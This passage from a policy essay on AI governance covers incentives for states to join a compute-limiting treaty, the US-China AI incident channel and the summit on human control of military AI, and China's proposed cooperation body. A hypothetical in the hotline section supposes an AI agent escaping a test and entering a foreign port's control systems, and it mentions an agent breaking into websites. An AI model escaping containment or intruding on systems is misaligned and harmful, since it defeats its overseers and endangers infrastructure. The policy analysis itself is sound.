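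Hosting the service elsewhere reduces that risk. The country could receive a yearly allowance to use an AI system running in an inspected data centre, and the operator could refuse dangerous requests and end the service after a violation. Criminals can still misuse a hosted model, but access doesn't give them the means to train a new one. However, a ministry whose tax office depends on a foreign service must trust the provider not to read its data or cut off the service during a dispute. The South Centre's demand for national control over data and for open models is partly a reaction to these risks.

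Money does not create this danger by itself. A country that receives $50 million a year can spend it on electricity or teachers, and no one needs to inspect its computers. But the country could buy chips with the money, and donors who worry about that will attach conditions. Donors' parliaments also have to approve the money, while a company can provide surplus computing time at little cost.

For a treaty that limits training, hosted access looks like the best offer to countries that could shelter a large data centre. A country whose main role is reporting incidents would benefit more directly from trained staff and testing equipment, because it can't do the job without them. Wealthy chip-making countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea need none of these, but would want compensation for lost sales, or at least a guarantee that competitors would not take the orders they refused.

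### Four objections to paying for participation

Recipients have good reason to doubt that the benefits will arrive. The IAEA's technical projects depend on voluntary gifts, and the capacity fund announced in Barbados had no named donors. Market access doesn't need a yearly appropriation, but it can disappear even faster. HeadTopics reported that the new American chip rule took effect three days after the government announced it. A government in Malaysia or Brazil could reasonably doubt an American promise of chips if a new rule can change the terms within days.

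A treaty could address this by binding the supplier as well as the recipient. If a certified country lost its supply without an agreed finding that it had broken the rules, its inspection duties could pause until the supply resumed. The ozone treaty contained a weaker version of this protection. The United States would be uncomfortable with it because it likes to change export controls quickly when it discovers smuggling, so a treaty would probably have to allow emergency restrictions for a fixed period.

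Another objection is that developers will evade the treaty by moving to excluded states, and a club that keeps members few and payments low leaves more of these. Defenders of such a club reply that a developer who moves still needs chips, and that nearly all advanced chips come from a supply chain the club could control. Large data centres also use too much electricity to hide easily. This reply is strong if the treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP but weak at 10²³, where a hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be enough. It also depends on China, because a country shut out by the club could buy Chinese chips, even if they were slower.

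Paying countries that might host evasion can also reward hold-up, and can create it. Suppose a treaty offers $100 million a year to any country with at least 10,000 advanced chips, as compensation for opening its data centres. A government with 6,000 then has a reason to buy 4,000 more to qualify. Paying people to stop doing harm creates similar problems. Members could limit the damage by fixing the list of eligible sites early, so that later construction earned nothing. They could also offer every certified country the same hosted access, which removes the reward for holding out but means giving it to some countries that would have joined without it.

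The remaining objection is that sharing computing power can spread the risk a treaty exists to control. The usual reply is hosted access, which addresses training well but is less effective for AI agents, because they can do damage using a system that somebody else trained. An inspector can confirm that nobody in a data centre is training a forbidden model and still know very little about what the permitted models there are doing. The operator would also have to monitor use, and governments that accepted hardware inspections might object strongly to a foreign operator reading their officials' requests.

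Payment could still work, but these objections suggest that a single global fund, open to all on equal terms, would be an inefficient way to get a training limit, because most of its money would go to countries whose participation isn't yet needed. The same fund would make much more sense for incident reporting.

### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. China's government published nearly the same terms the next day. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the technology, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

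The announcement was one of several results. The two governments had also agreed on a framework for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, a council to manage trade and a board for investment, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's commerce ministry told CCTV News that the first AI talks took place in New York within the existing economic consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng leading on both subjects.

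Discussing AI and tariffs in the same room makes a trade between them easier, but it doesn't show that one took place. Neither government has said that it accepted the AI channel in return for tariffs, or the reverse. What happened next suggests the issues were not closely linked. Three days before the presidents met again in November, the United States tightened its chip rules. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures if the United States went further, yet the AI discussion continued. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect what the leaders had agreed about its military use. If the United States had been offering chips in exchange for China's cooperation, it probably would not have restricted the supply just before the meeting.

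Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government first needs a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which events are serious enough to pass on and assign the work to technical staff. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

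Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and enters the control system of a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide within hours whether it is an attack. The United States could use the channel to explain what the agent is and how to stop it. But the warning would also reveal something about an American system, and Chinese officials might take it for a cover story. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubted that either side yet had a way to reassure the other.

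InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the September announcement did not define an incident or set a starting date. A Chinese commentary in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* expressed hope that the November talks would settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it failed to do so. The commentary also supported giving more countries a say, which would widen participation without adding a development fund or any other new subject.

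### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought "at least minimum guardrails" on AI would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

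Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar but narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it and how, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. A drone that picks its own target after an officer has approved the mission might satisfy one government's reading and violate the other's.

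The presidents' meeting was separate from the formal AI dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that officials would hold the next session of the dialogue on 27 November and would again prepare for it under the trade consultations. It is unclear whether that session took place on time or what it produced. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but it falls short of letting each other's inspectors see the tests.

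This channel is the narrow alternative to a large treaty. It includes the two most important parties, and neither has publicly demanded a fund, technology transfer or a chip concession in return for taking part, probably because the channel requires so little of them. They can decide what to report, and they don't have to give up any models or chips. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could support. Chan called a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

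The hotline could still help a later treaty, because both governments would need domestic reporting rules and staff who understand AI systems to use it, and a training limit would require the same things. But it could also make a treaty seem less urgent to leaders who can point to the hotline. It does nothing for countries such as Australia, which may suffer an incident but are not connected to the hotline.

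### China's offer to the countries outside

In July 2025, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China suggested Shanghai for its headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea again at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. Chinese officials said the organization would encourage joint innovation, help developing countries build their capacity, and coordinate rules and technical standards.

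Its likely membership was harder to judge from the launch. Representatives of more than thirty countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, attended a meeting where China's vice foreign minister presented the plan. Attending didn't make them members, and South Korea and Germany also have close ties to the American chip supply chain.

The plan puts development first. Li complained of a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. A government that has heard about capacity building for years and received very little may find a Chinese company with a working model and engineers to install it more attractive than another declaration. China can also offer many of its models as free downloads, which a country can run on hardware it already has. These cost China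 little to provide, but a data centre full of chips would be expensive, and Chinese companies need chips themselves.

As proposed, the organisation would not require its members to limit training or admit inspectors, so a state that rejects a narrow club could fall back on it. Such an outside option can increase the compensation a state needs to join the club. In the earlier invented example, inspections left state C worse off by 1, so it needed just over 1 in compensation to sign. If C could get Chinese help worth 2, but would lose that help by joining the inspection treaty, it would need just over 3, even though inspections were no more burdensome.

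That extra cost arises only if C has to choose between the Chinese organisation and a safety treaty. A country could join both unless one of them forbade it. An American-led club might well forbid it, because its chip controls would be worth less if members also installed Chinese hardware. Many governments would dislike having to choose. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia trade heavily with both powers, and all three are on the new American licensing list.

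If China joined the safety treaty itself, the Chinese organisation could provide the training and hosted services its members wanted, while a separate body could inspect data centres in China, the United States and anywhere else that mattered. China would have a reason to pay part of the cost because the assistance would bring it influence. The United States would have to accept that some of the states whose signatures it needed had joined because of help from its main rival.
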